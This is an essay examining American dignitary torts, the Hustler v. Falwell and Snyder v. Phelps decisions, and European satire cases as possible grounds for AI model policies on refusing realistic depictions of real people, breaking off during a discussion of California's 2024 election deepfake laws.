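# Dignitary harm in tort law as a basis for AI refusals to depict real people

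## How tort law separates injured dignity from falsehood and lost reputation

Tort law is the part of civil law that lets people sue those who have wronged them, usually for money and sometimes for an order to stop. Most tort cases concern harm to bodies, property or income. A smaller group, the dignitary torts, protects people's standing as persons who are owed respect. These torts include defamation, the privacy torts and intentional infliction of emotional distress. Dignitary harm is the injury people suffer when others treat them without that respect. It can occur even if nobody believes anything false about the victim or thinks less of them.

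The distinction now matters to companies that make AI models. Generative models can turn a sentence or a single photograph into a deepfake, an image, video or voice that looks or sounds like a recording of a real person when no such recording exists. Companies have to decide which of these requests their models should refuse. Deception is the obvious reason to refuse, since people may take a fake for a record of something that happened. A label saying that the depiction is fake, AI-made or satire would prevent almost all of that deception. But for more than a century, American courts have also heard complaints that don't depend on anyone being fooled, which a label may not resolve.

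### Two faces in advertisements

Around 1900, people who found their picture in someone else's advertisement could usually sue only for libel, which failed unless the use was defamatory, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *How the Rise of the Camera Launched a Fight to Protect Gilded Age Americans' Privacy*. Abigail Roberson, a teenager, brought a different kind of claim in *Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box Co* (1902), which reached the Court of Appeals of New York. She complained that a flour mill and a box company had printed about 25,000 copies of her portrait, under the words "Flour of the Family", without asking her. The posters hung in stores, warehouses and saloons, and people who recognised her scoffed and jeered. She said that the shock had put her to bed and that she had needed a doctor. She sought $15,000 and an order to stop the printing.

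She did not allege libel. The portrait was a good likeness, and the advertisement attributed no statement to her. Chief Judge Parker, writing for the majority, took her grievance to be simply that a recognisable picture of her drew attention to someone else's flour, and remarked that other people would have enjoyed the compliment. He ruled against her, reversing a lower court that had accepted her claim as one for invasion of a "right of privacy". Parker found no precedent for such a claim in his own court's decisions, traced the idea to an 1890 law review article, and saw no limit to such a right. If people could forbid the publication of their picture, he reasoned, they could also forbid a written description, a comment on their looks or habits, and eventually a spoken insult, which hurts many people more than a photograph does. In his view, the legislature could write a narrow rule for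 advertising, but a court could not because it had to decide by principle.

Parker eventually lost the argument, but was right to worry about where to stop. People suffer small affronts every day, and a model that declined to make any picture the person shown might dislike would decline most satire and a fair amount of journalism.

He also left open the possibility of a libel claim. New York's penal code at the time treated as libel any wilful publication, in pictures or words, that exposed a person to "contempt, ridicule, or obloquy". He thought a woman's portrait in an advertisement for certain medicines might qualify, as might a portrait in a degrading posture. Neither example requires an express false statement. Libel law in 1902 thus already covered some of the harm that lawyers now call dignitary, which is one reason why libel and dignitary harm are hard to separate.

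New York's legislature took up Parker's suggestion, and the statutory right it created still exists, as Spears (2008) notes. It covers the use of a name, portrait or picture for advertising or trade. The law professors Robert Post and Jennifer Rothman recount in *The First Amendment and the Right(s) of Publicity* (2020) that Parker ran for president in 1904 and said he did not intend to let cameramen photograph him. Roberson sent him a long, indignant letter quoting his own opinion.

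Within three years, the Supreme Court of Georgia reached the opposite result in *Pavesich v. New England Life Insurance Co* (1905). An advertisement in the *Atlanta Constitution* showed Paolo Pavesich, an artist, beside a sickly, badly dressed man. It presented Pavesich as the man who had bought life insurance and the other as the man who had not, and a testimonial under Pavesich's picture praised his policies. He had never held a policy with the company or made the statement. The company's agent had got the negative from a photographer. A trial court dismissed the case before hearing evidence, but all the justices of the Supreme Court voted to let it proceed.

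Justice Cobb found two separate claims in the one petition, and his opinion is the clearest statement of the distinction in the early cases. The first claim was libel. The testimonial was harmless on its face, but Pavesich's friends knew that he had no policy, and they would conclude that he had lied, either for money or for nothing. That claim requires both the falsehood and the friends' lower opinion of him. The second claim, for violation of privacy, requires neither, so it would stand even without the false testimonial. Cobb wrote that the company had no more authority to display Pavesich's features in its advertising than it would have had to make him stand on exhibition in person. He could recover without proving any particular financial loss.

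Cobb described the injury behind the second claim in two somewhat different ways. The first was the "humiliation and mortification" of having one's picture displayed somewhere one would never choose to go, such as a saloon or a brothel. The second was loss of freedom, because a man whose face an advertiser uses is under another's control and "in reality a slave without hope of freedom". The comparison is grotesque coming from a Georgia court forty years after emancipation, but it shows that Cobb was concerned with loss of control as well as insult. That concern would apply even to a flattering picture in a respectable place.

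Cobb also limited the right. People can waive it, but only as far as the purpose of the waiver implies, so allowing one person to use a picture for one purpose does not allow everyone to use it for any purpose. Lawyers would now call this the scope of consent. People who seek office open their conduct to scrutiny, but Cobb doubted that even the President had given up all control over where his picture was displayed. He left open whether printing someone's likeness could be part of expressing an opinion about them. An advertisement, in his view, expressed no opinion, so freedom of the press gave the insurance company no defence.

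### What a plaintiff has to prove

Later courts and scholars sorted claims like these into separate torts, each with its own elements, the facts a plaintiff must prove to win. The usual reference is the Restatement, a summary of American common law that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, practitioners and professors, writes to guide courts. For privacy, the current text is still the Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Second, Torts, § 652* (1977). Post is one of the two lead drafters of its replacement. The first draft covers defamation, according to The ALI Adviser's *Annual Meeting Spotlight on Defamation and Privacy*, and the Institute's *The ALI Reporter* (2026) still listed the replacement as a current project that summer.

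**Defamation** requires a false statement about the plaintiff that reaches at least one other person and tends to lower the plaintiff's standing in the community. The defendant must also have been at least careless. A public figure, meaning someone open to wider comment because of office, fame or a role in a public controversy, must instead prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. The injury lies in what other people come to believe, so even a vile insult is not defamation if only the victim hears it.

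**False light** also depends on falsehood, but the false impression need not damage anyone's reputation. Under the Restatement's section on the tort, which SeltzerWiki's *False Light and Publicity* reproduces, the defendant must give publicity to something that puts the plaintiff before the public in a false light, and must know of the falsity or recklessly disregard it. The false light must also be highly offensive to a reasonable person, a threshold that recurs through the privacy torts. This means that a reasonable person would find the treatment seriously degrading, not merely unwelcome. If somebody fabricated an interview in which a bereaved father weeps and forgives his son's killer, the father could have a claim even if viewers admired him for it.

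For defamation, telling one person is enough. False light and disclosure of private facts require "publicity", which the American Law Institute defines as communication to the public at large, or to so many people that the matter is substantially certain to become public knowledge. A small newspaper or a widely distributed handbill meets this requirement, but a remark to a small group does not. A fake that circulates in a private chat of six people might therefore support a defamation claim but not a false light claim.

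**Disclosure of private facts** applies when the defendant publicises true information about the plaintiff's private life that is highly offensive to reveal and of no legitimate concern to the public. The last condition excludes matters of public concern, the political, social and newsworthy subjects on which American law protects speech most strongly. Even so, the Institute warned that the Supreme Court had not settled whether a state may impose damages for publishing true facts. The tort fits genuine intimate photographs but fits fabricated ones badly, because an invented scene discloses no true fact about the plaintiff.

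**Intrusion upon seclusion** is an intentional intrusion, physical or otherwise, into someone's solitude or private affairs that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. The Institute's examples include watching an upstairs window through binoculars, tapping a telephone and opening private mail. The intrusion is wrongful even if the intruder never shows anyone what they saw or recorded. Generating an invented bedroom scene does not involve looking into a real bedroom, so this tort too does not cover most deepfakes, unless the user got the source photographs by spying.

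**Appropriation**, which descends from *Pavesich*, is the use of someone's name or likeness without permission for the user's own benefit. In its commentary, the Institute concedes that hurt feelings helped bring the rule about, but describes the resulting right as something like property, which its owner can license to others. The benefit need not be commercial, although some state statutes require it to be. Appropriation is also the only one of the four privacy torts without a "highly offensive" test. Post and Rothman consider the omission deliberate and its effect intolerable, because a literal reading would cover biographers, historians, newspapers and directory publishers. Many states have added commercial conditions to limit the tort.

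**Intentional infliction of emotional distress** requires extreme and outrageous conduct that intentionally or recklessly causes severe distress. The conduct need not involve a falsehood or an audience. This tort has the strictest requirements of the six, and the First Amendment restricts it further when the target is a public figure, as the Supreme Court held in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988).

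The table compares the six. Its last column is inferred from the elements, assuming viewers see and understand the label.

| Tort | Falsity? | Reputational loss? | Publication? | Commercial use? | High offensiveness? | Does a label defeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defamation | Yes | Yes, or a tendency to cause it | Yes, to one other person | No | No | Usually |
| False light | Yes | No | Yes, to the public | No | Yes | Usually |
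| Disclosure of private facts | No, the facts are true | No | Yes, to the public | No | Yes | No, but a pure invention discloses no fact |
| Intrusion | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Appropriation | No | No | Not as a separate element | Only in some states | No | No |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | No | No | No | No | Stricter: "extreme and outrageous" | No, though it may make the conduct less outrageous |

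A label usually works against the two torts that depend on a false belief, because it removes the belief. But a sketch that everyone recognises as invented can still imply a factual accusation, and the label may be lost when somebody crops the picture and reposts it. A label is irrelevant to the other four torts, which don't require anyone to be misled. Roberson objected to the flour poster even though her neighbours did not misunderstand it.

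### A value that courts name and seldom define

This scheme relies heavily on the "highly offensive" test, but the law has no worked-out account of the dignity it protects. Abraham and White, in *The Puzzle of the Dignitary Torts* (2018), argue that dignity in tort law has been little more than a label that judges invoke and almost nobody analyses, even as it has received more and more attention in constitutional law. They attribute this partly to the method of the common law. Judges decide one cause of action at a time, adjusting the elements of libel in a libel case and of intrusion in an intrusion case, so they never have to say what the torts have in common.

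Abraham and White also doubt that the dignitary torts have one thing in common. Gregory Keating's review for Jotwell (2018) describes two conceptions of dignity that they distinguish. The first is status, meaning the bearing and deference that go with a rank, and the second is the equal worth of every human being. Traditional defamation law leans towards the first, since it protects a place in other people's esteem that some have and others lack. Keating's example of the second is *Fisher v. Carrousel Motor Hotel*, in which a white employee snatched a plate from a black guest's hand while throwing him out because of his race. The grab did no significant bodily damage, but it was an actionable battery because of the contempt it expressed.

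Keating doubts that common-law method explains the neglect. The same method allowed the dignitary torts to grow for two thirds of the twentieth century, and allowed judges to build a general law of negligence out of scattered parts. He finds Abraham and White's other explanation, a historical one, more convincing. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court subjected defamation to the First Amendment. Constitutional limits then spread to neighbouring torts wherever they touched speech, and courts stopped developing those torts. This seems the better account. It also means that the lack of American doctrine on dignity is weak evidence that dignity is unimportant or that nobody could define it, because courts have little reason to refine a tort when they expect claims under it to fail on constitutional grounds.

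The First Amendment restrains governments and leaves private companies free to decline lawful work. Whether a company should do so is a separate question, because the speech that the courts were protecting has the same value to its audience whether a government or a company suppresses it.

In *Re-imagining the Dignitary Torts* (2021), Sugarman and Boucher propose treating offensive battery, assault, false imprisonment, defamation, invasion of privacy, malicious prosecution and several other torts as one kind of wrong, an affront to dignity that causes distress without direct physical harm. They argue that the differences between these torts arose because the doctrines developed separately, and that nothing justifies them. They would replace these differences with a single standard, under which a victim should recover for wrongful conduct that is highly offensive and causes more than minor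 harm. Most American jurisdictions already apply roughly that standard to invasions of privacy. Extending it to the other torts would make it much easier to sue over vicious verbal harassment, which now has to meet the stricter "extreme and outrageous" test, and would rule out claims for trivial touching.

The standard is attractive to anyone writing a rule about depictions because it depends on how the picture treats the person, not on whether anybody believed it. But it suits defamation poorly, since a sober false report that an accountant is insolvent can ruin the accountant without degrading anyone. The second half of the test is also hard to apply in advance. A court can assess how much harm a picture did, but a model has to decide before the picture exists and so can only estimate its audience and effect.

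Post has offered the fullest account of what makes conduct "highly offensive." He has argued since the 1980s, and restates with Rothman, that people form their identities partly by absorbing the attitudes of those around them, and that their sense of themselves as worthy of respect continues to depend on how others treat them. A community therefore has what Post calls civility rules, norms that define what respect requires. The dignitary torts enforce the most important of these rules. Someone raised under these rules experiences a serious breach as demeaning, and the law presumes the injury from the breach.

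Post's account answers Parker's remark that other girls would have been flattered. The question is whether the flour company broke a rule of respect that the community shared, not whether Roberson was unusually sensitive. A judge or jury can consider that question without measuring anyone's feelings. A written policy could in principle use the same test, which makes the theory more usable than one based on the particular victim's distress.

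The theory's weak point is its reliance on community norms. Post and Rothman acknowledge that what counts as highly offensive depends on context and changes over time. In 1905 a respectable man could call it mortifying to see his face in any advertisement, but few people would say so now. A community's norms may also be bad. Civility in the Georgia of *Pavesich* included a racial etiquette that degraded much of the state's population, and a theory that takes its norms from the surrounding society has no obvious means of its own to reject them. The theory reaches the right result in *Fisher* only if one adds the principle of equal worth.

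### Four interests behind one likeness

Appropriation is the tort closest to what an image generator does, but it gives judges the least guidance on why the use is wrong. Post and Rothman trace the confusion about this tort to that lack of guidance. Judges and legislators use one claim, called either appropriation or the right of publicity, to protect four different interests, and the case for overriding someone else's speech differs for each.

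The first is an interest in one's *performances*. Hugo Zacchini made his living as a human cannonball, and a television station showed his entire act, about fifteen seconds long, on the evening news. In 1977 the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not shield the station. His grievance was economic, close to a copyright claim, and had little to do with feelings.

*Commercial value* is the market worth of an identity apart from any performance. Kareem Abdul-Jabbar sued General Motors because viewers of a car advertisement might think he endorsed the car. Johnny Carson won against Here's Johnny Portable Toilets although the court thought customers were unlikely to believe he was involved. The harm was that the joke could reduce the value of the name he sold to others. People who aren't famous can have such claims too. Facebook users, for example, objected that the company had used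 them in advertisements aimed at their own friends.

*Control* is the interest in deciding how others use one's likeness, and a right that protects it requires no proof of harm. Cobb's passage about enslavement falls under this interest, as does a New York bill of 1897 that would have made it a crime to print anyone's portrait without written consent. California enacted a ban on unauthorised portraits two years later. Post and Rothman take the underlying value of personal autonomy seriously, but they warn that a general right of control could suppress a great deal of ordinary information, since it would let lawyers object to directory listings and historical figures object to films.

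Finally, *dignity* is the interest in not being degraded by the use of one's identity. The singer Tom Waits, who refused on principle to appear in advertisements, said he was shocked and humiliated when a Doritos commercial used a voice like his. Models have sued over the use of their pictures in strip club advertisements, and other plaintiffs have sued over the spread of intimate videos. Post and Rothman would protect this interest with a separate tort, a "right of dignity", that requires the plaintiff to show that the use was highly offensive. This would restore the test that appropriation lacks and set the limit that Parker could not find in 1902, though that limit would be only as firm as people's agreement about what is highly offensive.

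Post and Rothman argue that the existing torts leave a gap that a separate right of dignity would fill. Suppose someone posts a realistic video, clearly labeled as fake, of a schoolteacher eating from a dog's bowl. The label rules out defamation and false light. The video reveals no private fact, and its maker spied on nobody. If the maker wanted to amuse friends and gave no thought to the teacher, a claim for emotional distress is doubtful. Appropriation fails in any state that requires a commercial purpose. Yet many people would say that the video wrongs her, and a right of dignity would let a court consider whether it does. Post and Rothman call their proposed right an "ideal tort", meant to clarify claims that courts now conflate, and no state has adopted it in that form.

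The old cases give limited help in defining injured dignity. Post and Rothman are not certain what caused the public outrage over *Roberson*. It may have been the publication of the picture, its use to advertise flour, its display in saloons or the fact that the plaintiff was a girl of seventeen. Georgia law has become no clearer since *Pavesich*. In her online guide, the Right of Publicity Roadmap, Rothman interprets a 2013 decision, *Bullard v. MRA Holding*, as suggesting that a private person in Georgia can recover only the value of the appropriation and nothing for injured dignity. But in their article, she and Post cite the same decision as recognising both kinds of injury.

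### What a refusal policy consists of

An AI company that wanted its model to respect any of these interests would have to build the decision into several places. It would start with written rules, namely usage policies for customers and more detailed internal guidance on which requests the model should fulfil, decline or fulfil in altered form. These rules can use terms such as "degrading" or "public figure", but a person or system still has to apply them.

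Much of that application happens through training. Developers show the model examples of requests with good responses, or reward the responses that human or automated raters prefer, until it tends to decline what the rules forbid. Because the model relies on this learned disposition instead of looking up a statute each time, it can handle requests that no rule-writer foresaw, but it can also respond wrongly to requests that the rules plainly cover.

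Most image and video services use separate programs, called filters, to check what users submit and what the generator produces. A prompt filter can detect a name, a sexual term or an uploaded photograph of a face, and stop the job before the generator starts. An output filter examines the finished picture and can withhold it if an innocent prompt produced something objectionable. A prompt may reveal a purpose that isn't visible in the picture, and the picture may show the likeness of someone the prompt didn't name. Neither the prompt nor the picture reliably shows whether the person depicted agreed.

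A system can fail by producing what its policy forbids or by over-refusing, declining a request that the policy, correctly interpreted, allows. Tightening a filter to reduce the first kind of error generally increases the second. Tort liability does not determine the right balance between them, because a company may choose to forbid pictures that no court would penalise. If its policy forbids labelled caricatures of senators, a model that declines to draw one has made no error, and any objection must be to the policy.

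## Hustler Magazine v. Falwell: cruel satire of a public figure

A company that lets people request caricatures of politicians has to decide how cruel the caricatures may be. The leading American decision on cruel satire, *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), concerned a parody that was labeled as one and fooled nobody, but still distressed its target.

### A verdict for distress alone

The parody ran on the inside front cover of *Hustler*'s November 1983 issue and imitated a series of advertisements for the liqueur Campari, in which celebrities talked about their "first time", meaning their first taste of the drink. *Hustler*'s editors copied the layout, added the name and picture of Jerry Falwell, a nationally known minister who commented on politics, and invented an interview with him. In it he recalled drunken sex with his mother in an outhouse and came across as a hypocrite who preached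 only when drunk. The foot of the page carried a small-print notice not to take the advertisement seriously, and the table of contents listed it as fiction.

Falwell sued the magazine and its publisher, Larry Flynt, for libel, invasion of privacy and intentional infliction of emotional distress. According to the Supreme Court's opinion, reproduced on Justia, the trial judge threw out the privacy claim. The jury rejected the libel claim because nobody could reasonably take the parody as a description of actual events. But it awarded Falwell $100,000 in compensation for his distress, plus $50,000 in punitive damages from each defendant. *Hustler* printed the parody again while the case was pending.

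The case isolates dignitary harm unusually well because the jury found that no reader would believe the story, which left Falwell only the magazine's treatment of him to complain about. Two labels identifying the piece as parody had not prevented that harm. The federal appeals court upheld the award, reasoning that whether the parody stated any facts was irrelevant because the only issue was whether publishing it was outrageous enough. In 1988 all eight justices who took part voted to reverse.

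### Why "outrageous" was not enough

Chief Justice Rehnquist, writing for seven of the eight justices, did not deny the injury and called the parody "gross and repugnant in the eyes of most". Falwell argued that anyone who intentionally and outrageously hurts another person should pay damages, whether or not the words were true. Rehnquist thought that rule sensible for most of life, but in debate about public affairs it would make political cartoonists liable, since they often mean to hurt. He cited Thomas Nast's long campaign of drawings against William "Boss" Tweed, the corrupt leader of New York's political machine, and an early cartoon of George Washington as an ass.

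*Hustler* might still be distinguished from Nast because it had gone much further. Rehnquist conceded that the parody was inferior to the great cartoons, and that a principled standard separating the two would do little harm to public debate. But he doubted that such a standard existed and was sure that "outrageous" did not supply one, because jurors could apply the word according to their own tastes and views, or their dislike of a particular expression.

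This argument concerns who decides and by what test, so it would fail if somebody produced a test that different people applied in the same way. It applies only partly to AI companies. A jury punishes a speaker after publication, so cartoonists who cannot predict the verdict may avoid a subject altogether, whereas a refusal denies the user one picture, which they may be able to draw by hand or get elsewhere. But a jury's taste governs only one case, while a popular model would apply the tastes of the people who trained it to everyone who asked.

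The Court required proof of **actual malice** instead of outrageousness, meaning that the speaker made a false statement of fact knowing it was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was. Despite the name, ill will is irrelevant. The Court had imposed this requirement on public officials who sue for defamation in *New York Times v. Sullivan*. It reasoned that some error is inevitable in free debate and that speakers who feared liability for every mistake would say too little. *Hustler* extended the requirement to public figures who sue for emotional distress over publications like this one.

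A public figure suing over pure parody cannot meet this requirement. A parody that no one takes as fact contains no false statement of fact, so its author cannot have knowingly made one. Justice White, who agreed with the result, wrote separately that *Sullivan* had little to do with a case in which the jury had found no assertion of fact. He was right that the fit is odd. In effect, the Court added a falsehood requirement to a tort that otherwise has none, so a public figure who sues over satire can no longer recover for the degradation alone.

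### From the target to the subject

*Hustler* left open what would happen to a plaintiff who had never sought attention, such as Albert Snyder. His son Matthew, a Marine, died in Iraq, and members of the Westboro Baptist Church, which believes that God punishes the United States for tolerating homosexuality, travelled to Maryland to picket the funeral. Their signs included "Thank God for Dead Soldiers" and "You're Going to Hell". According to Justia's *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), seven picketers stood on public land about 1,000 feet from the church where the funeral was held for half an hour, as the police had directed. Snyder saw only the tops of the signs and learned what they said from the television news. A jury awarded him $10.9 million, which the trial judge cut to $5 million.

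The Supreme Court set the award aside by eight votes to one. Chief Justice Roberts asked whether the content, form and context of the speech showed that it dealt with a matter of public concern, rather than whether Snyder was a public figure. One or two signs may have referred to the Snyders, but the speech mainly concerned the conduct of the nation, its armed forces and the Catholic clergy. The First Amendment therefore protected it, even though a jury had found it outrageous. Roberts called outrageousness "a highly malleable standard" and repeated Rehnquist's worry that it would let jurors impose liability based on their own tastes.

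So the protection now covers some attacks that hurt private people, but it is much less certain how far it covers pictures of them. The signs were words, and none depicted Albert Snyder. One of the picketers had also posted a long denunciation of the family on the church's website. That post is the part of the case closest to a deepfake, but the Court declined to consider it because internet postings might raise different issues. Roberts described the holding as narrow. Justice Breyer joined him on the understanding that states could still protect private individuals in some cases, such as when a speaker exposes the most intimate details of someone's life to draw attention to a cause. Justice Alito dissented and would have let the verdict stand because, in his view, the church had endless other ways to make its argument and had no need to attack a grieving father.

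### What remains of a right of dignity

These decisions leave little room in public debate for the right of dignity that Post and Rothman propose. That right rests on a community's civility rules, which satirists break on purpose. Post and Rothman accept that courts will not enforce those rules in public discourse, which they define as the speech through which people form public opinion, unless the plaintiff proves actual malice. They suggest that for a likeness this would mean proving that the defendant deliberately misled the public into thinking the person had taken part in the depiction or endorsed it. A clear label would normally defeat such a claim, so in public discourse the right would rarely protect people from labelled degrading depictions, even though it is meant to cover them.

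They think the right would probably survive in advertising, where courts protect speech mainly for the information it gives buyers. It also survives for speech on matters of purely private significance. Their best-known example is the professional wrestler Hulk Hogan, who sued the news and gossip site Gawker for publishing part of a video of him having sex with a friend's wife. He won, and the Florida court found that the explicit footage exploited public curiosity and served no legitimate public interest. The Supreme Court took a similar view of sex videos that a San Diego police officer had made off duty.

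Post and Rothman admit that they cannot easily reconcile such cases with the rest of the doctrine. In *Snyder*, the Court insisted that a statement's inappropriate character is irrelevant to whether it deals with a matter of public concern. Yet some judges treat highly degrading sexual material as private largely because it is degrading, even when its subject is famous and its publisher is a news outlet. Post and Rothman attribute this to the strong influence of civility rules on judges.

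The parody of Falwell was also sexual and degrading, and the Court protected it. But Hogan's video recorded something that had happened in private, while *Hustler* invented a story to comment on a preacher's public character. A realistic sexual deepfake of a politician falls between the two, because its maker invented the scene, as *Hustler* did, but what people see resembles the Hogan tape.

### Courts that weigh dignity against satire

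German judges have been willing to draw the line that Rehnquist thought impossible. *A Comparative Perspective on the First Amendment* explains that the German constitution, the Basic Law, ranks human dignity and personal honour above free speech. In 1987 the Federal Constitutional Court considered cartoons that showed Franz-Josef Strauss, the premier of Bavaria, as a pig copulating with another pig that wore a judge's robes. The publisher argued that the cartoons were art. The judges agreed, and added that it was not their job to tell good art from bad. They still ruled against the publisher, because they found that the cartoons were meant to strip Strauss of his dignity by showing him in bestial sexual conduct. They held that art must always give way when it conflicts with human dignity.

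According to the table of German decisions in the University of Texas School of Law's *Constitutional Law*, the court held that artistic freedom does not protect caricatures that attack the core of personal honour. A related doctrine denies protection to abusive criticism, which *Treatment of Hate Speech in German Constitutional Law Part II* describes as derogatory statements with little or no connection to a political message. These limits still apply. Alpmann Schmidt (2026), a publisher of legal training materials, lists abusive criticism, formal insults and attacks on human dignity as the cases in which personal honour prevails over free speech without balancing.

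The German rule allows a good deal of harsh satire. Three years before the pig decision, the same court considered street theatre that put Strauss on a float with prominent Nazis. It held that artistic freedom should protect the performance unless there was evidence of very serious harm to him. Comparing a politician to a Nazi is arguably harsher than comparing him to a pig, but in the pig case the judges objected to the sexual humiliation rather than the severity of the criticism.

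Even so, the pig in the robes suggests why Rehnquist was sceptical. The robes plainly referred to the judiciary, so the cartoon was making some point about Strauss and the courts, and judges had to decide that this point did not justify the sexual imagery. German lawyers still argue about such decisions. After a court banned publication of a comedian's abusive poem about President Erdoğan of Turkey, the German Bar Association (DAV (2021)) argued that the poem and its performance formed a single work that criticised Erdoğan's conduct and was not mere abuse.

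The painting at issue in the European Court of Human Rights case *Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v. Austria* (2007) is physically closer than the Hustler parody to what an image generator makes. The Austrian artist Otto Mühl painted "Apocalypse" for a 1998 exhibition at the Secession, a Vienna gallery. The canvas, about four and a half metres wide, showed 34 people in sexual situations, among them Mother Teresa, a cardinal and several politicians of the right-wing Freedom Party. Mühl painted the bodies but used enlarged newspaper photographs for the heads, and put black bars over some of the eyes. One of the politicians, Walter Meischberger, sued the artists' association that ran the gallery.

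The first Viennese court to hear the case distinguished dignity from falsehood. It found that the painting resembled a comic strip and obviously did not represent reality, but that showing a man in such a position could still degrade him. It ruled for the association because it gave artistic freedom more weight. An appeal court disagreed, banned the association from showing the painting and awarded Meischberger about €1,450.

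The European Court held by four votes to three that the ban violated the association's freedom of expression. The majority emphasised that the work was a caricature because the bodies were unrealistic and exaggerated. They also said that politicians must tolerate more criticism than other people, and that Mühl may have been answering the Freedom Party's attacks on his work. Some of their other reasons were unrelated to satire. Meischberger was among the least known people in the picture, a visitor had already covered most of his figure with red paint, and the ban had no limit in time or place. The decision is therefore weaker authority for protecting degrading satire than its result suggests. The Court's guide to its case law still cites it for the rule that judges should examine limits on satire "with particular care". Polymenopoulou, in *Does One Swallow Make a Spring?*, finds that the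 Court has gradually widened its idea of satire without privileging art over other expression.

The dissenting judges disagreed about whether the painting was satire. Judge Loucaides thought it was not, because he found no message in it, only "senseless, disgusting" images. Judges Spielmann and Jebens accepted that it could be satire but would still have upheld the ban, because in their view everyone is owed dignity, famous or not. Judges across three Austrian courts and one European court therefore split over whether the painting had a point and whether having one mattered. That is fairly good evidence for Rehnquist's view of such standards. But American judges make the same kind of judgement when they decide that a sex tape is of no public concern, so the split doesn't prove that the European judges were wrong to try.

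### A naked president

In July 2025 the animated comedy *South Park* aired a similar picture in an episode where President Trump sues the town. The residents settle partly by agreeing to produce messages in his favour. The first message, which closes the episode, shows a realistic deepfake of Trump staggering through a desert and stripping naked while a narrator praises his love for the country and mocks the size of his penis. Earlier that month Paramount, whose cable channel broadcasts the show, had agreed to pay $16 million to settle a lawsuit Trump had brought over a CBS interview.

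Under *Hustler*, a claim for emotional distress would fail because Trump is a public figure and no reasonable viewer would think the scene showed something he actually did. *Snyder* supports the same result, because the episode's dominant theme was a president's use of lawsuits against media companies. The only real risk is the exception for purely private matters, and the episode's plot makes that risk small.

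Trump might instead invoke the right of publicity, which does not depend on distress or falsehood. His lawyers threatened something like this in 2016, after the painter Illma Gore made an unflattering nude portrait of him titled "Make America Great Again". In *Drawing Trump Naked*, Kadri uses the dispute to criticise what he calls the educative theory of free speech, under which courts protect a portrayal only as far as it gives the public accurate information. One court used such reasoning to deny protection to a play that imitated the Marx Brothers, because the play was not biographical. The *South Park* scene is vulnerable under that theory, since an invented body gives voters no accurate information about the president.

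Kadri argues that the First Amendment should also protect speakers for their own sake, as participants in public debate. He concludes that using someone's likeness in that debate should rarely lead to liability and that Trump probably should not win. He accepts that people have narrow interests in preventing certain uses of their image, and expects deepfakes and revenge porn to make those interests harder to reconcile with free speech. His theory easily covers *South Park*, because its creators were visibly taking part in an argument, and the scene drew its political meaning from the twenty minutes of story before it. The theory helps less when a user asks for a realistic picture of the president naked and gives no reason.

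The German test gives no clear answer. The scene humiliates Trump sexually, which counts against it. But it does not show him in a sexual act, and the nudity serves the joke by turning compulsory flattery into ridicule. Spielmann and Jebens quoted the free speech scholar Eric Barendt, who thought a "computerized image" of a naked celebrity should count as an assault on her dignity even if its maker meant it as parody. But Barendt was writing about satire that amounts only to insult. The European Court's majority would probably side with the programme because Trump holds high office. But it would have to find the exaggeration in the situation, since it could not rely on painted bodies or black bars.

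### When ridicule looks like a recording

The audience saw nothing resembling footage of the act in any of the three older cases. *Hustler* printed an ordinary picture of Falwell and did not show the outhouse. Strauss was drawn as a pig. Mühl came closest because he used real faces, but he put them on bodies that no one could mistake for real ones.

Realism makes people more likely to take a joke for fact, as some may have done with a parody video of Kamala Harris in 2024. *Fakes and Deepfakes* (2022), a student note in the *Alabama Law Review*, observes that video and audio have a credibility that printed words lack. Even when everyone knows the scene is fake, watching a convincing likeness of a person undergo an insult is different from reading it. A caricature openly presents its author's opinion of someone, but a realistic nude also gives viewers something close to the experience of seeing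 that person undressed. Knowing that the body is invented does not entirely remove the exposure.

Rehnquist wrote that cartoonists had made Lincoln's gangling posture and Franklin Roosevelt's jutting jaw memorable in a way no photographer could have. Artists show what they think through distortion, and most of that is lost in a realistic depiction. Under the student note's rule, which rests on a similar idea, a deepfake counts as caricature only if it exaggerates for critical effect.

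Requiring the exaggeration to be visible in the face or body would be a mistake. California's courts ask whether someone who uses a celebrity's likeness has transformed it into new expression, and they look for a change in meaning more than in appearance. Members of the band No Doubt won on this test against a video game company because its exact digital copies of them performed rock songs, as the band did in life. An exact copy of a president stripping in a desert means something quite different from anything he does in office. The realism is also part of the joke in *South Park*, because the rest of the show looks like crude paper cut-outs, and a policy that allowed ridicule only in drawings would rule that joke out.

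The parody of Falwell would lose much less. Suppose *Hustler*'s editors had asked a video generator for the outhouse scene, with the same disclaimer on the screen. The video would contain no more factual claims than the printed page, so the reasoning in *Hustler* would seem to protect it equally. But the accusation that Falwell was a drunk and a hypocrite was already complete in print, and the video would add only the sight of him having sex with his mother. A company could refuse to make that video and still let its model write the fake interview or draw the cartoon, and the satirist would lose almost nothing they wanted to say about him.

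## The Harris parody video: when a realistic joke may pass for a record

The jury in *Hustler* was sure that no reader would believe the parody of Falwell. A cloned voice makes it harder to be sure of such things. On July 26, 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a mock campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris, then Vice President and a candidate for president. An AI-generated copy of her voice narrated it. According to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls, the voice called itself "the ultimate diversity hire" and said that anyone who criticised it was both sexist and racist. MediaPost's *Political Commentator, Lawmaker Press Challenge To Minnesota's 'Deep Fake' Ban* quotes another line, in which the voice said Harris was the candidate because Joe Biden had "finally exposed his senility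 at the debate".

Kohls put "parody" in the video's title. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced the video on X anyway, and on September 17 he signed two bills on election deepfakes, AB 2839 and AB 2655. Kohls sued within minutes. The state defended both laws mainly as a way to keep voters from acting on false beliefs about a candidate. The litigation therefore tests whether deception is a reason to restrict a depiction, much as *Hustler* tested whether degradation is.

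### What the California laws required

AB 2839 applied to people who distributed election deepfakes in the 120 days before an election (The Washington Times, 2025). It prohibited digitally made or altered media that portrayed a candidate or elected official doing or saying something they had not. The ban applied if the media would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be "an authentic record" of what it showed and was reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances. Similar provisions covered fakes of election officials, ballots and voting machines that might falsely undermine confidence in the result. Anyone who received such a fake could sue for damages, even if the defendant had only reposted it.

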